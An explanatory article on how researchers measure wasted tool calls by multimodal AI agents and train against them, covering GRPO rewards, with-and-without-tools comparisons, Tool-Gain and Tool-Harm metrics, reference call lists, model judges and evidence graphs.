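# Unnecessary tool calls in multimodal agents: how to measure them and how to train against them

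## Tool calls in multimodal agents and the ways they can be wasted

A multimodal agent is an AI system that answers questions about images, video or documents and can call external software while it works. It is built around a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Its tools are external functions that crop images, extract printed text, search the web or run code. A tool call is one request from the model to a tool.

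Tools let an agent inspect details too small to see at normal size and look up facts that images don't contain. But tool calls take time and computing power, and many don't help. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), which announced the company's first models that could manipulate images while reasoning, listed "redundant or unnecessary tool calls" among their limitations. OpenAI has since retired those models, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) judged 68.0% of calls removable in a sample of runs by general tool-using agents, which work mainly with web pages and files.

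### The agent loop

The agent starts with an image and a question. The model writes some reasoning, then either answers or calls a tool by writing its name and arguments, such as the coordinates of the region to crop. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reasons further, makes another call or gives a final answer. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes this cycle in a commercial Google model as "Think, Act, Observe". The model plans, runs Python code that crops, rotates or annotates the image, and then inspects the new image, which the system has added to its context window (the text and images available to the model at each step).

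Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, write the full record of one attempt as

τ = (r₁, c₁, o₁, r₂, c₂, o₂, …, rₙ, cₙ, oₙ, y)

where r is the reasoning before a call, c is the call (a tool and its arguments), o is the result and y is the final answer. This record is the trajectory. The number of calls, n, is not fixed in advance, because the model itself chooses when to stop. A call together with its result makes up one tool turn.

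Ye and colleagues point out that every tool result stays in the context, so the model processes it again on each later turn. An unnecessary call near the start of a long trajectory therefore wastes more computation than the same call just before the answer.

The set of tools varies from agent to agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, worked with seven, which cover most of what such agents do:

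| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Image description | An account of the whole scene: objects, layout, visible entities |
| Text recognition (OCR) | The text visible in the image |
| Object location | A box around the object or phrase that the agent named |
| Region description | The colour, shape, texture or content of one region |
| Object counting | The number of objects of a given kind |
| Web search | Snippets of text from outside sources |
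| Calculator | A computed value |

Many agents also have image search, which takes a picture as the query, and a code interpreter, which can replace several of the tools above. In *AgentVista* (2026), a benchmark of difficult, realistic visual tasks, cropping was the most frequent image operation in the code that the models ran.

Yu and colleagues label each tool turn with the tool's name and a number, such as OCR_1, so that the agent can cite that turn's result. Each sentence of the agent's answer comes with a provenance record, a structured note that identifies the supporting tool turn and describes how it supports the sentence.

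### An example: the age of a café

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A photograph shows the front of a café and carries the date stamp 2019. The question is how old the café was at that moment. The stamp is easy to read, but the café's name appears only on a small sign, too small for the model to read at full size. The agent makes five calls:

1. It crops the sign.
2. It runs text recognition on the crop and obtains the café's name.
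3. It runs text recognition on the same crop again and obtains the same name.
4. It searches the web for the name and finds the founding year, 1987.
5. It uses a calculator to subtract 1987 from 2019.

The agent answers "32 years" and cites calls 2, 4 and 5.

The answer is right and its citations are sound, but the agent could have made fewer calls. Call 3 was wasted. Call 5 supplied the number in the answer, but the model could have done the subtraction without a tool. Call 2 depended on the crop from call 1, even though the answer doesn't cite that crop.

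### Outcome rewards and GRPO

Reinforcement learning is a common way to teach agents to use tools. The model attempts many questions, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest reward, called an outcome reward, is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Some versions also require a valid output format. In either case, the number of tool calls does not affect the reward.

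Some questions are much easier than others, so training has to compare each attempt's reward with the reward expected on that question. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second model, typically about as large as the one in training. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second model. GRPO samples several attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. It subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread, to get the attempt's advantage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage is entirely relative to the other attempts at the same prompt, which is why developers often run GRPO with many more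 samples per prompt than other methods.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the café question:

| Attempt | Tool calls | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| B (the trajectory above) | 5 | Correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| C | 9 | Correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| D | 0 | Wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

The mean reward is 3/4, or 0.75. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.75. Dividing that sum by three, one less than the number of attempts, gives 0.25, and the square root of 0.25 is the sample standard deviation, 0.5, which Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) use in *$R^2$*. Dividing each difference by 0.5 gives the last column. Dividing the sum by four instead of three would give advantages of about +0.58 and −1.73, with the same ranking.

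Training then makes the text of attempts A, B and C more probable and that of attempt D less probable. Attempt C made three times as many calls as attempt A but has the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues identify this as the gap in outcome rewards, because the advantage does not distinguish efficient from inefficient tool use among correct attempts.

The outcome-reward version of GRPO also doesn't distinguish between tool calls within a single attempt. It assigns the attempt's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote. In attempt B, the tokens that requested the second reading of the sign and those that requested the web search all get +0.5.

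If all four attempts had been correct, or all four wrong, each reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Such questions contribute no learning signal from correctness, so *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions on which a trial batch of attempts produced both successes and failures. An outcome reward therefore doesn't train the agent to stop calling tools on easy questions, which it always answers correctly with or without them.

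### How calls go to waste

Sometimes an agent calls a tool for a question that doesn't need one. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a picture of street food. Before answering, it wrote and ran Python code that only reloaded and displayed the original picture, without cropping or enlarging it. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try. The café question, by contrast, does require outside information. Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether a question needs tools from whether each call is useful, because an agent can make worthless calls even on a question that needs tools.

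Repetition is the easiest kind of waste to spot, although definitions of it differ. Ye and colleagues count a call as a repeat when its tool, arguments and result all closely match those of an earlier call. Long and colleagues count a call as redundant when its purpose is to find evidence that an earlier call already targeted. The second reading of the café sign is a repeat under both definitions, while two differently worded searches for the founding year would probably be a repeat only under the second. The purpose-based definition catches more waste, but someone has to judge what each call was for. It can also count a reasonable retry as redundant. If the first reading had returned a garbled name, for example, the agent would have been rereading the sign for evidence it still lacked. In the worst case, the agent repeats calls in a loop until it reaches its call limit, and never answers.

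An agent can also make a new call but look for the wrong thing. The café agent might search for the history of the street, or crop the menu board instead of the sign. The tool then returns accurate information that is irrelevant to the question. Long and colleagues treat this as a fault in the agent's intention before the call. They distinguish it from a later fault, in which the right tool returns the right evidence and the model fails to incorporate it.

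An agent may ignore a result that was worthless or one that was essential, and the call was a mistake only in the first case. The agent didn't need a description of the café's awning, but it did need the search result "founded in 1987", even if it overlooked it. Ye and colleagues call the second case an evidence gap, in which a clue that could have advanced the task goes unused and the agent turns to side searches. Removing the original call would save a little money but wouldn't improve the answer. A model can also use a result but misread it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that visual misinterpretation could spoil an answer even when the tool calls had moved the reasoning forward.

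Finally, some calls fail, for example because the search service times out or the code contains an error. The agent causes some of these failures, as when it supplies arguments that the tool does not accept, but others are outside its control. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark of conversations between users and tool-using agents, had to allow for responses that described what an interface was for but contained no live data. An agent cannot foresee such a response, so a metric that groups it with repeated calls partly measures the tools rather than the agent.

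### Unnecessary, uncited and unhelpful calls

Researchers often group several of these faults under one label. *ET-Agent* (2026), for example, instructs an automated judge to count a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused in later reasoning or does not contribute to the final answer. The judge then gives a single yes or no for the whole trajectory, so the café trajectory, with its one repeated reading, gets the same verdict as a trajectory with ten.

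Three properties are worth keeping apart. A call is unnecessary if the agent would have answered equally well without it; a redundant call, which seeks evidence the agent already has, is one kind of unnecessary call. A call is uncited if no sentence of the final answer names its result as support. A call is unhelpful if its result added nothing new and correct that the agent went on to use. The café calls show how the three can diverge:

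| Call | Unnecessary? | Uncited? | Unhelpful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crop the sign | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Read the name | No | No | No |
| 3. Read the name again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Search for the founding year | No | No | No |
| 5. Subtract the years | Yes | No | No |

Call 1 shows why a missing citation is weak evidence of waste. Preparatory steps such as cropping or locating an object often go uncited because the answer relies on what the next tool extracted. In other cases, the uncited call is unnecessary. Yu and colleagues describe a question about when the motorcycle manufacturer shown in a picture first entered racing. One version of their agent called image description, text recognition and web search, but its answer cited only the description and the search. A further-trained version skipped text recognition and still answered correctly, which is good evidence that the call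 had been unnecessary there.

The calculator call (call 5) is the reverse case, since it was cited and helpful but the agent did not need it. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real trajectories, where calls that supplied new, correct information often occurred on problems the agent could also solve without tools. A citation also does not prove that the model relied on the result. Yu and colleagues state that their provenance records show whether the cited evidence supports a claim, not what happened inside the model.

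This definition of "unnecessary" has two complications. First, it relies on hindsight. A search that times out counts as unnecessary because the agent would have answered equally well without it, but the attempt may have been sensible when the agent made it. Second, whether a call is unnecessary depends on which other calls remain in the trajectory. The agent could skip either reading of the café sign and still get the name from the other, but if it skipped both, it would have nothing to search for. Ye and colleagues and Long and colleagues deal with this second problem by counting the later call as the repeat, which fits the ordinary sense that the first reading was worth making.

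Overreliance means calling tools by habit, or accepting their results, when the model's own perception or reasoning would do as well or better. A habit shows up across many questions, so one stray repetition, like the second reading of the café sign, would not establish it. The habit can be extreme. Yan and colleagues, who call it "blind tool invocation", report that their training method cut redundant calls from 98% to 2%. Misplaced trust in results can cause errors even in a trajectory with no surplus calls. Suppose the café's sign also read "since 1987" in letters the model could see clearly, and text recognition returned "since 1937". An agent that accepted the tool's version would answer 82 years, and counting its calls would not reveal the error.

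## Comparing runs with and without tools

The first measurement to make is a matched no-tool run: the same agent answers the same questions twice, once with its tools and once without them. Each question then falls into one of four cells. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Cell | Without tools | With tools | Questions | Questions with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | Right | Right | 58 | 38 |
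| Wrong both ways | Wrong | Wrong | 23 | 20 |
| Rescued by tools | Wrong | Right | 10 | 9 |
| Spoiled by tools | Right | Wrong | 9 | 8 |

Accuracy is 67% without tools (58 + 9) and 68% with them (58 + 10). The outcome changed on 19 questions, but ten wrong answers became right and nine right answers became wrong, so accuracy barely moved. An agent that kept the ten gains and avoided the nine losses would score 77%. The last column shows that the agent called a tool unnecessarily on 46 of the 75 questions where it used one, since it had answered those 46 correctly without tools.

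Two answers changed even though the agent made no call. This can happen by chance or because the prompt includes a description of the tools (the schema). In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore split the accuracy difference into gains and losses with and without a call. In the table, that gives (9 − 8) with a call + (1 − 1) without one = +1.

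### Two trained agents without their tools

Guo and colleagues ran this comparison on Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open-source agents that write Python code to manipulate images and do calculations. They used 15 benchmarks covering real-world understanding, text recognition, charts and mathematical reasoning. They ran each agent as released and then with a prompt that forbade code. As a further reference, they trained a Pure-Text Reasoner on examples from DeepEyesV2's training pool that another model had rewritten without tool calls.

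The table below covers only questions on which the agent called a tool, and compares each agent with itself under the no-code prompt.

| Agent and task family | Questions with calls | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, real-world | 2,195 | 59.1% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| DeepEyesV2, text recognition | 3,275 | 69.7% | 20.4% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
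| DeepEyesV2, charts | 7,499 | 68.1% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, reasoning | 15,175 | 39.8% | 37.1% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| DeepEyesV2, all | 28,144 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme, all | 804 | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

DeepEyesV2 called tools on nearly every question, but it could answer 61.7% of those questions without them. Tool calls corrected about a quarter of the answers it got wrong without tools (9.3 of 38.3 percentage points). Thyme called tools on only about 3% of questions. It could answer 75.3% of those without tools, and tool calls corrected about 18% of the rest. Results were similar when the Pure-Text Reasoner was used as the reference.

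Guo and colleagues also report that at least one of the two non-tool settings solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. Using two settings gives two chances to solve each problem, which raises both figures. DeepEyesV2 without tools solved only about 85% of the problems it had solved with tools. The Thyme figure also includes the many problems that Thyme solved without calling a tool even though tools were available.

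Tools did help on some tests. They raised DeepEyesV2's score from 33.1% to 41.5% on TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning about natural scenes. But they lowered its score from 866 to 814 on OCRBench, a text-recognition test scored out of 1,000.

Tools did not reliably reduce the amount of text the models generated, either. DeepEyesV2 generated 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without, Thyme 272 and 259, and the Pure-Text Reasoner 275. These counts leave out what the tools returned, so they understate how much the models had to process in the runs with tools. The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. On V\*, which asks about small details in large photographs, DeepEyesV2 generated 354 tokens with tools and 56 without. On the hard mathematics benchmark MathVision, it generated 904 with tools and 1,626 without.

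### What the calls contributed

Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, read every trajectory that contained a call and label it on three scales:

| Scale | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Information gain | Novel, confirmatory, irrelevant |
| Output quality | Useful/correct, partially useful, wrong/failed |
| Integration | Used correctly, ignored, misused/misinterpreted |

The researchers instructed the judge to use "novel" rarely, and never for a call that only redisplayed the original image. A trajectory counted as a genuine contribution only if the output was novel, correct and correctly used. If the output was at least partly correct but only confirmed the model's existing conclusion, the trajectory counted as redundant confirmation. The researchers checked a random 40% of the labels by hand and broadly agreed with them.

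The most common role of DeepEyesV2's tool calls was redundant confirmation in text recognition (63.6%), charts (56.6%) and reasoning (47.7%). In real-world understanding, 63.7% of its trajectories were classed as having failed or non-contributory calls. Genuine contributions were most common in reasoning, at 40.4%. But DeepEyesV2 could answer 59.7% of its "genuine contribution" questions without tools, and Thyme could answer 79.4% of its own.

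The researchers also tested which part of the tool loop mattered. They took finished trajectories and either kept the agent's call and blanked out the result, or kept the result and deleted the call. The agent then answered from the edited record. Blanking out the results lowered DeepEyesV2's score on the chart benchmark ChartQA only from 88.1 to 87.1, whereas deleting the calls lowered it to 80.2. In all four families, its pattern of right and wrong answers also stayed closer to the original when the calls remained. Much of its behaviour apparently depends on having written the code, perhaps because writing out a calculation is a form of reasoning.

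Thyme's answers stayed slightly closer to the original when it kept the tool results, but this is weak evidence because Thyme called tools on only 123 of about 15,000 reasoning questions, which left almost nothing to edit. About 10% of its reasoning answers still switched between right and wrong, so most of those switches must have come from something other than the edits, probably ordinary variation between runs.

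### Tool-Gain and Tool-Harm

Some agents benefit much more from their tools. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six models with and without image tools on five benchmarks. DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2, gained nothing from its tools on any of them. Tools raised the score of Mini-o3, an agent trained for long visual searches, from 33.7% to 55.0% on VisualProbe, a test of search in high-resolution images. The null results therefore apply only to particular agents and benchmarks.

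Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, made the four-cell comparison less dependent on luck. They had each agent answer every question five times without tools. A question counted as easy for that agent if at least four answers were right and as hard if at most one was. They left out the questions in between. The agent then answered five more times with tools available, which gives two measures:

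Tool-Gain = (1/5N) Σ over hard questions and responses of u · c

Tool-Harm = (1/5N) Σ over easy questions and responses of u · (1 − c)

N is the number of test questions, u is 1 if the response used a tool and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the response was correct and 0 otherwise. Tool-Gain is thus the share of all responses that both used a tool and answered a hard question correctly. Tool-Harm is the share of all responses that both used a tool and answered an easy question incorrectly.

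The results, averaged over five benchmarks, include CodeV, another code-writing agent, and Metis, which Yan and colleagues trained to avoid blind tool invocation:

| Agent | Used tools on easy questions | Used tools on hard questions | Tool-Gain | Tool-Harm | Accuracy change with tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.19% | 0.12% | +0.73 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 7.85% | 6.11% | +0.83 |
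| CodeV | 22.5% | 14.8% | 1.26% | 1.19% | +0.31 |
| Metis | 27.3% | 32.6% | 1.14% | 1.10% | −0.54 |
| Beacon | 77.1% | 94.8% | 9.29% | 6.16% | +1.96 |

Beacon has the largest gap between gain and harm, about 3.1 points, but it also has the highest harm. It used tools in 77% of its responses to easy questions, so its advantage is in accuracy rather than in making fewer tool calls. Thyme and CodeV used tools more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

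Five attempts reduce the role of luck but don't remove it. Suppose an agent without tools gets a question right 30% of the time. The chance of at most one success in five is 0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 53%, so the question will often count as hard. If the agent calls a useless tool every time, it will still be right 30% of the time, and each correct answer will add to Tool-Gain. Tool-Harm grows in the same way on questions the agent gets right 70% of the time. Chance therefore raises both Tool-Gain and Tool-Harm for agents that call tools constantly, and the gap between the two is more informative than either alone.

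Wang, Shi and colleagues also built the comparison between attempts with and without tools into Beacon's training reward. The agent makes eight attempts at each question. A correct attempt without tools earns 1. A correct attempt with tools earns 0.25 if any of the eight attempts succeeded without tools, and 1 otherwise. Wrong answers earn 0. Adding this reward to ordinary GRPO widened the gap between gain and harm from 1.39 to 2.54 points. The rest of Beacon's lead came from giving the agent hints on its hardest training questions.

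The labels come from the agent's own current attempts, whereas AdaTooler-V, another trained agent, bases its labels on how much tools help a larger teacher model. But one lucky answer can determine a label. When the researchers added forced tool-free attempts to each group, a lucky success became more likely, so the reward too often favoured answering without tools and the agent's tool use collapsed.

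### Choosing the no-tool run

Thyme's results on V\* show how much this choice matters. Guo and colleagues measured 82.7% with tools and 83.8% without, while Wang, Peng and colleagues measured 83.2% with tools and 80.2% without. Tools seem to hurt in the first study and help in the second mainly because the no-tool scores differ by 3.6 points, while the scores with tools differ by only 0.5. Both teams removed tools by changing the prompt, but they used different prompts.

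For the run without tools, it is better to delete the tool description than to leave it in and forbid calls. Ma and colleagues tried both on two Qwen vision-language models. Forbidding calls gave lower average accuracy than deleting the description, by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% with its crop tool and 53.0% with no tool description, a benefit of 8.2 points. If the baseline were the run with calls forbidden, the benefit would appear to be 21.2 points.

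An agent that has always worked with tools can do very badly without them, even with a clean prompt. On BabyVision, a test of spatial and perceptual reasoning, DeepEyesV2 scored 11.4% with tools and 1.4% without, while the other four agents scored between 11% and 16% without tools. DeepEyesV2's average in the table above is positive only because of this benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, tools lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points on average, and its Tool-Harm slightly exceeded its Tool-Gain.

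The base model, before agent training, avoids this problem because it never learned to depend on the tools. But comparing it with the trained agent mixes the effect of tools with the effect of everything else the agent learned. Across the five benchmarks in *Beacon*, the base model averaged about 49.8%, Beacon without tools 51.6%, and Beacon with tools 53.5%. Almost half of Beacon's improvement over the base model remained without tools.

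Ma and colleagues found that, at least for cropping, the trained agent without its tool is a fair reference. Models trained with the tool but tested without it scored 63.6% and 68.1%, close to the 64.4% and 67.8% of models given the same training without the tool. The base model is more useful for holding difficulty constant when comparing several agents. When Wang, Shi and colleagues used it to sort questions into easy and hard, Beacon kept its lead over Metis, with a gap of 2.15 points against 0.80 on four benchmarks.

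### Prompts that push tool use

The prompt for the run with tools also affects the comparison, because if it requires tool use, the agent's calls reflect the instruction rather than its own judgement. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore edited each agent's official prompt to permit tools without requiring them. Beacon's evaluation prompt instructed it to write code only when necessary, but they say the rest of that prompt matched the one they had used to generate training examples, which included the instruction "Do not do arithmetic mentally." An agent that followed this instruction would use a calculator for 2019 − 1987 in the café example, and some of Beacon's calls on easy questions may have the same cause.

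Intermediate runs can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the tools. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, did this with text-only agents on school mathematics problems padded with distracting text. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% with ordinary reasoning and 86.8% with a tool-style prompt but no tools. It scored 48.8% with a calculator that returned nothing useful and 76.6% with a working one. The working calculator therefore raised the score by almost 28 points over the useless one, but the agent still did worse than without tools. Part of the fall to 48.8% may come from the model's reaction to useless results rather than from the calling format. On questions that required finding facts in text, the overall loss was at most 2.5 points.

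### How many runs to make

A single pair of runs exaggerates how much tools change. Suppose tools make no difference to a question and the agent gets it right with probability p either way. The question will land in the "rescued" cell with probability p(1 − p), and in the "spoiled" cell with the same probability. At p = 0.5, that is 25% each. DeepEyesV2's 9.3% rescued and 9.4% spoiled could be real effects that cancel out, or largely noise. A second no-tool run helps distinguish the two, because it shows how many answers change when the conditions stay the same.

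Noise affects the overall scores too. In the 100-question example, the one-point gain has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the data are compatible with a substantial gain or loss. Because both runs use the same questions, a paired test is the right one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) suggests resampling the questions many times and recomputing the difference each time.

Using more questions reduces this error, and averaging repeated runs reduces the error from variation in the agent's own behaviour. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference about 36, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Three runs are often too few, since *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that averages of three runs put the weaker of two closely matched coding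 agents ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws. Most of the accuracy changes in the table of five agents are below one point, so they can't establish that tools helped or hurt.

### Test questions the model has seen before

A model may have seen the test questions during training. It can then answer from memory in the no-tool run, which makes its tools look less necessary than they would be on new questions. One way to check is to hide the images and measure how often the model is still right, but a high score doesn't prove memorisation. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese exam benchmark, reports that models averaged 51.47% without images and attributes this mainly to eliminating options and using subject knowledge.

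A sharper check is to alter the image so that the correct answer changes. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) gives the example of redrawing a speed-limit sign with a different number while keeping the rest of the scene much the same. A model that memorised the original answer will tend to repeat it.

Web search creates the opposite bias. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents whose searches turn up the benchmark's own pages, sometimes with the answer. This inflates the score of the run with tools and makes search look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. Anyone testing a search agent should check the pages it retrieved, especially for rescued questions.

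### Why the comparison can't identify wasted calls

The no-tool run removes every call at once, so it cannot show which call in a trajectory was wasted. In the café example, the agent can't read the sign without tools and would probably answer wrongly. The question then correctly falls in the "rescued" cell, but that cell covers all five calls, including the repeated reading of the sign and the needless subtraction. When tools spoil an answer, the comparison also doesn't show which result misled the agent. If an agent is reliably right with and without tools, it didn't need its calls to reach the answer, though a user may still have wanted a source for it.

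*ToolVision* (2026) uses a similar comparison to choose training questions, treating it as a signal about the question and not as a check on individual trajectories. The signal also depends on the model, since a stronger model may read directly what a weaker one needs a tool to see.

A tool can clearly help overall even when many calls to it are wasted. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 6.9 points higher on V\* with its crop tool than without it. But when Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced its crops one at a time with random crops from the same image, 56% of the replacements made almost no difference to how strongly the model favoured the correct answer.

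## Deciding which individual calls were wasted

To label individual calls, an evaluator has to check each one against a reference, which can be a list of the calls a person considers necessary, another model's judgement, or a set of facts that the agent has to establish. These methods give different labels even on a trajectory as short as the café example.

### Comparing calls with a reference list

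*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides reference lists for 1,590 tasks. Each task comes with a short first-person video, a simulated user and a database. In one task, a shopper holding two bottles of wine wants the cheapest wine under 150 yuan from the same country as the bottle with the gold cap. The agent has to recognise the bottle, look up its country, search for matching wines and add the right one to the cart.

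For each task, two annotators independently listed the key tool calls. Their agreement was 96.92%, and the researchers settled the disagreements. Annotators completed about 2.2 tasks an hour, so writing two lists for every task takes roughly 1,450 hours.

The benchmark's basic process measures are forms of recall, the share of the listed calls that the agent made. Extra calls can't lower recall, so an agent could get a perfect score by calling every tool with every plausible argument. The benchmark limits this by allowing at most 200 calls per task and by also requiring, for full success, that the final database match the one the listed calls produce. The database check catches an unwanted purchase but not a needless lookup, which leaves the database unchanged.

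Liu, Niu and colleagues therefore added five efficiency measures. For each task, let r be the number of calls on the list, a the number of calls the agent made (including repeats) and m the number that match. Let S be the number of tasks completed with full success. Recall is Σm / Σr, and the five measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Tool precision | Σm / Σa | Share of the agent's calls that are on the list |
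| Tool F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Balance of precision and recall |
| Tool efficiency | S / Σa | Successes per call |
| Turn efficiency | S / total dialogue turns | Successes per turn |
| Token efficiency | S / total tokens | Successes per token |

Only precision and F1 depend on which individual calls match the list. The last three measures show the resources used per success but don't identify which calls increased that use.

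Precision was low for all eight models. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest, at 8.92%. Gemini-3.1-Pro had 8.40% but more successes per thousand calls (9.95 against 7.89). Gemini succeeded on about 35% of tasks, so 9.95 successes per thousand calls works out to about 35 calls per task. The reference lists average only about four calls per task.

Many of the other calls were probably wasteful, but not all. An agent may find the right fact with a different tool, or start with a partial product name, which EgoBench's search tools are designed to accept. Such calls can count as mismatches even when they help.

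Calls also differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi-K2.6 had more successes per call than Qwen3.6-Plus but fewer per token. One likely reason is that Kimi usually makes only a few calls per turn, so the system resends the video and the conversation more often.

In the café example, suppose the list contains the crop, one reading of the sign and the web search. The agent's five calls have a recall of 100%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 75%. With 15 more calls, recall would still be 100%, but precision would fall to 15%. The labels also depend on who wrote the list. Someone who knew that the text-recognition tool could enlarge part of an image might leave out the crop, which would make call 1 a mismatch. If the list included the subtraction, call 5 would count as a match.

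### Asking a model to judge

A model judge needs no reference list. In ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues had a judge read each dialogue, estimate the minimum number of calls and put every call into one of four categories:

- **Efficient call:** it adds new information and belongs to a minimal route to the answer.
- **Redundant call:** it duplicates earlier work, or the task didn't need it.
- **Justified attempt:** it produced nothing new, but it was reasonable to try.
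- **Justified retry:** it repeats a call because the earlier result was faulty, incomplete or ambiguous, or because the data change from moment to moment.

The judge then scores the dialogue's efficiency on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. It is instructed to assess the decision to make a call from the call, its arguments and what the agent already knew, not from the tool's response. This addresses hindsight, because the judge can label a sensible search as a justified attempt even if it timed out.

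An agent that never calls a tool scores 1.0 for efficiency, "even if tools should have been used." Its separate relevance score is 0 in that case, so neither score should be interpreted alone.

GPT-5.4-mini had the best efficiency score of nine models, 0.696, but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3% of requests. It made 3.6 API calls per dialogue. It answered 28.3% of opening requests without calling an API, and succeeded on only 44.3% of those. Claude Opus 4.8 made twice as many calls and scored 0.604 for efficiency, but it completed 69.6% of requests.

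In one dialogue, the user wanted to know about a Samsung phone, but the tool's alphabetical list of brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini requested the same list again and gave up. It scored 0.75 for efficiency and completed none of the user's three requests. Opus 4.8 guessed brand numbers that weren't on the list and looked up three of the phones that one guess returned. It then told the user that the database was unreliable and answered from its own knowledge. It scored 0.50 for efficiency, but a separate judge passed all three of its answers.

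Gholami and colleagues found moderate agreement between their judge and human annotators on five quality scores, including efficiency. Weighted kappa was 0.53, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores are for whole dialogues, so we can't use this figure to determine how often the judge puts a single call in the wrong category.

*MIRA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of labels for an agent that answers questions about medical images. The agent can zoom, rotate, measure, mark regions or points, and search the web. For each answer in which the agent used a tool, a GPT-4o judge labelled the tool use as needed, optional, unnecessary or harmful. The paper counted "needed" and "optional" as useful tool use. The "unnecessary" row below covers the other two labels, "unnecessary" and "harmful".

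| Label | Untrained model with tools | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Needed or optional | 56.2% | 73.8% |
| Unnecessary | 34.9% | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 8.9% | 1.6% |

Tools lowered the untrained model's average accuracy across nine benchmarks from 57.3% to 53.0%. After training, the model scored 61.4% with tools disabled and 64.7% with them enabled.

The rise in useful tool use is harder to interpret. The 73.8% includes answers with optional tool use, which the model might have given without tools, so it is not the share of answers that needed them. The percentages also leave out answers without tool calls, so a model could improve them either by dropping useless calls or by giving up on difficult questions where it needed a tool but tended to use it badly.

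MIRA gives a single label to all the tool use behind an answer. The café agent can't read the sign without a tool, so all its tool use would count as needed, including the repeated reading and the subtraction. The "harmful" label is still worth borrowing, because listing redundant calls doesn't identify tool results that misled the agent.

### Checking calls against an evidence graph

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of calls with a list of things the agent may need to establish. Its benchmark, TAE-Bench, appeared in November 2026 and has 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent follows stated rules, for example when checking receipts against a reimbursement policy. In the 43 strategy tasks, it has to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet.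 All models use the same 27 tools.

Each task has an evidence graph. The nodes are conditions that a program can check: a fact in the materials, a rule, an intermediate result or the required state of a file. The links record which conditions support others. In an expense audit, for instance, the contents of a receipt and the policy's rule on alcohol both support the conclusion that a claim is for alcohol. The agent can meet the receipt condition by extracting the text or by viewing the original image, so the graph doesn't require a particular tool.

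Three experts solved every task independently. The team then pooled the evidence from their solutions, merged duplicates, traced each fact to its source and worked backwards from the required answer to fill gaps. The graphs have 11,846 nodes in total, or about 62 per task.

A program labels the calls in each run as follows:

1. If a call fails, the program labels it an **error**.
2. If an earlier successful call used the same tool with the same arguments, the new call is a **repeat**. Failed calls don't count here, so a retry after an error can still earn credit.
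3. The program checks the result of every other call against the conditions that no earlier call has met. If the result meets at least one, the call is **effective**. Later calls can't earn credit for the same condition.
4. After the run, the program looks at what the effective calls used. If one of them read a file that an earlier call had created, the earlier call becomes effective too. The same applies to scripts, new folders, and file names that the agent had to discover.
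5. The program follows these connections backwards until it finds no more calls to credit.
6. The remaining successful calls are **redundant**.

Steps 4 and 5 credit preparatory work. Writing a script earns no credit by itself, but if the agent runs the script to save a table and then finds a required figure in that table, all three calls earn credit. Calls labeled as errors or repeats keep those labels even if a later call used their results.

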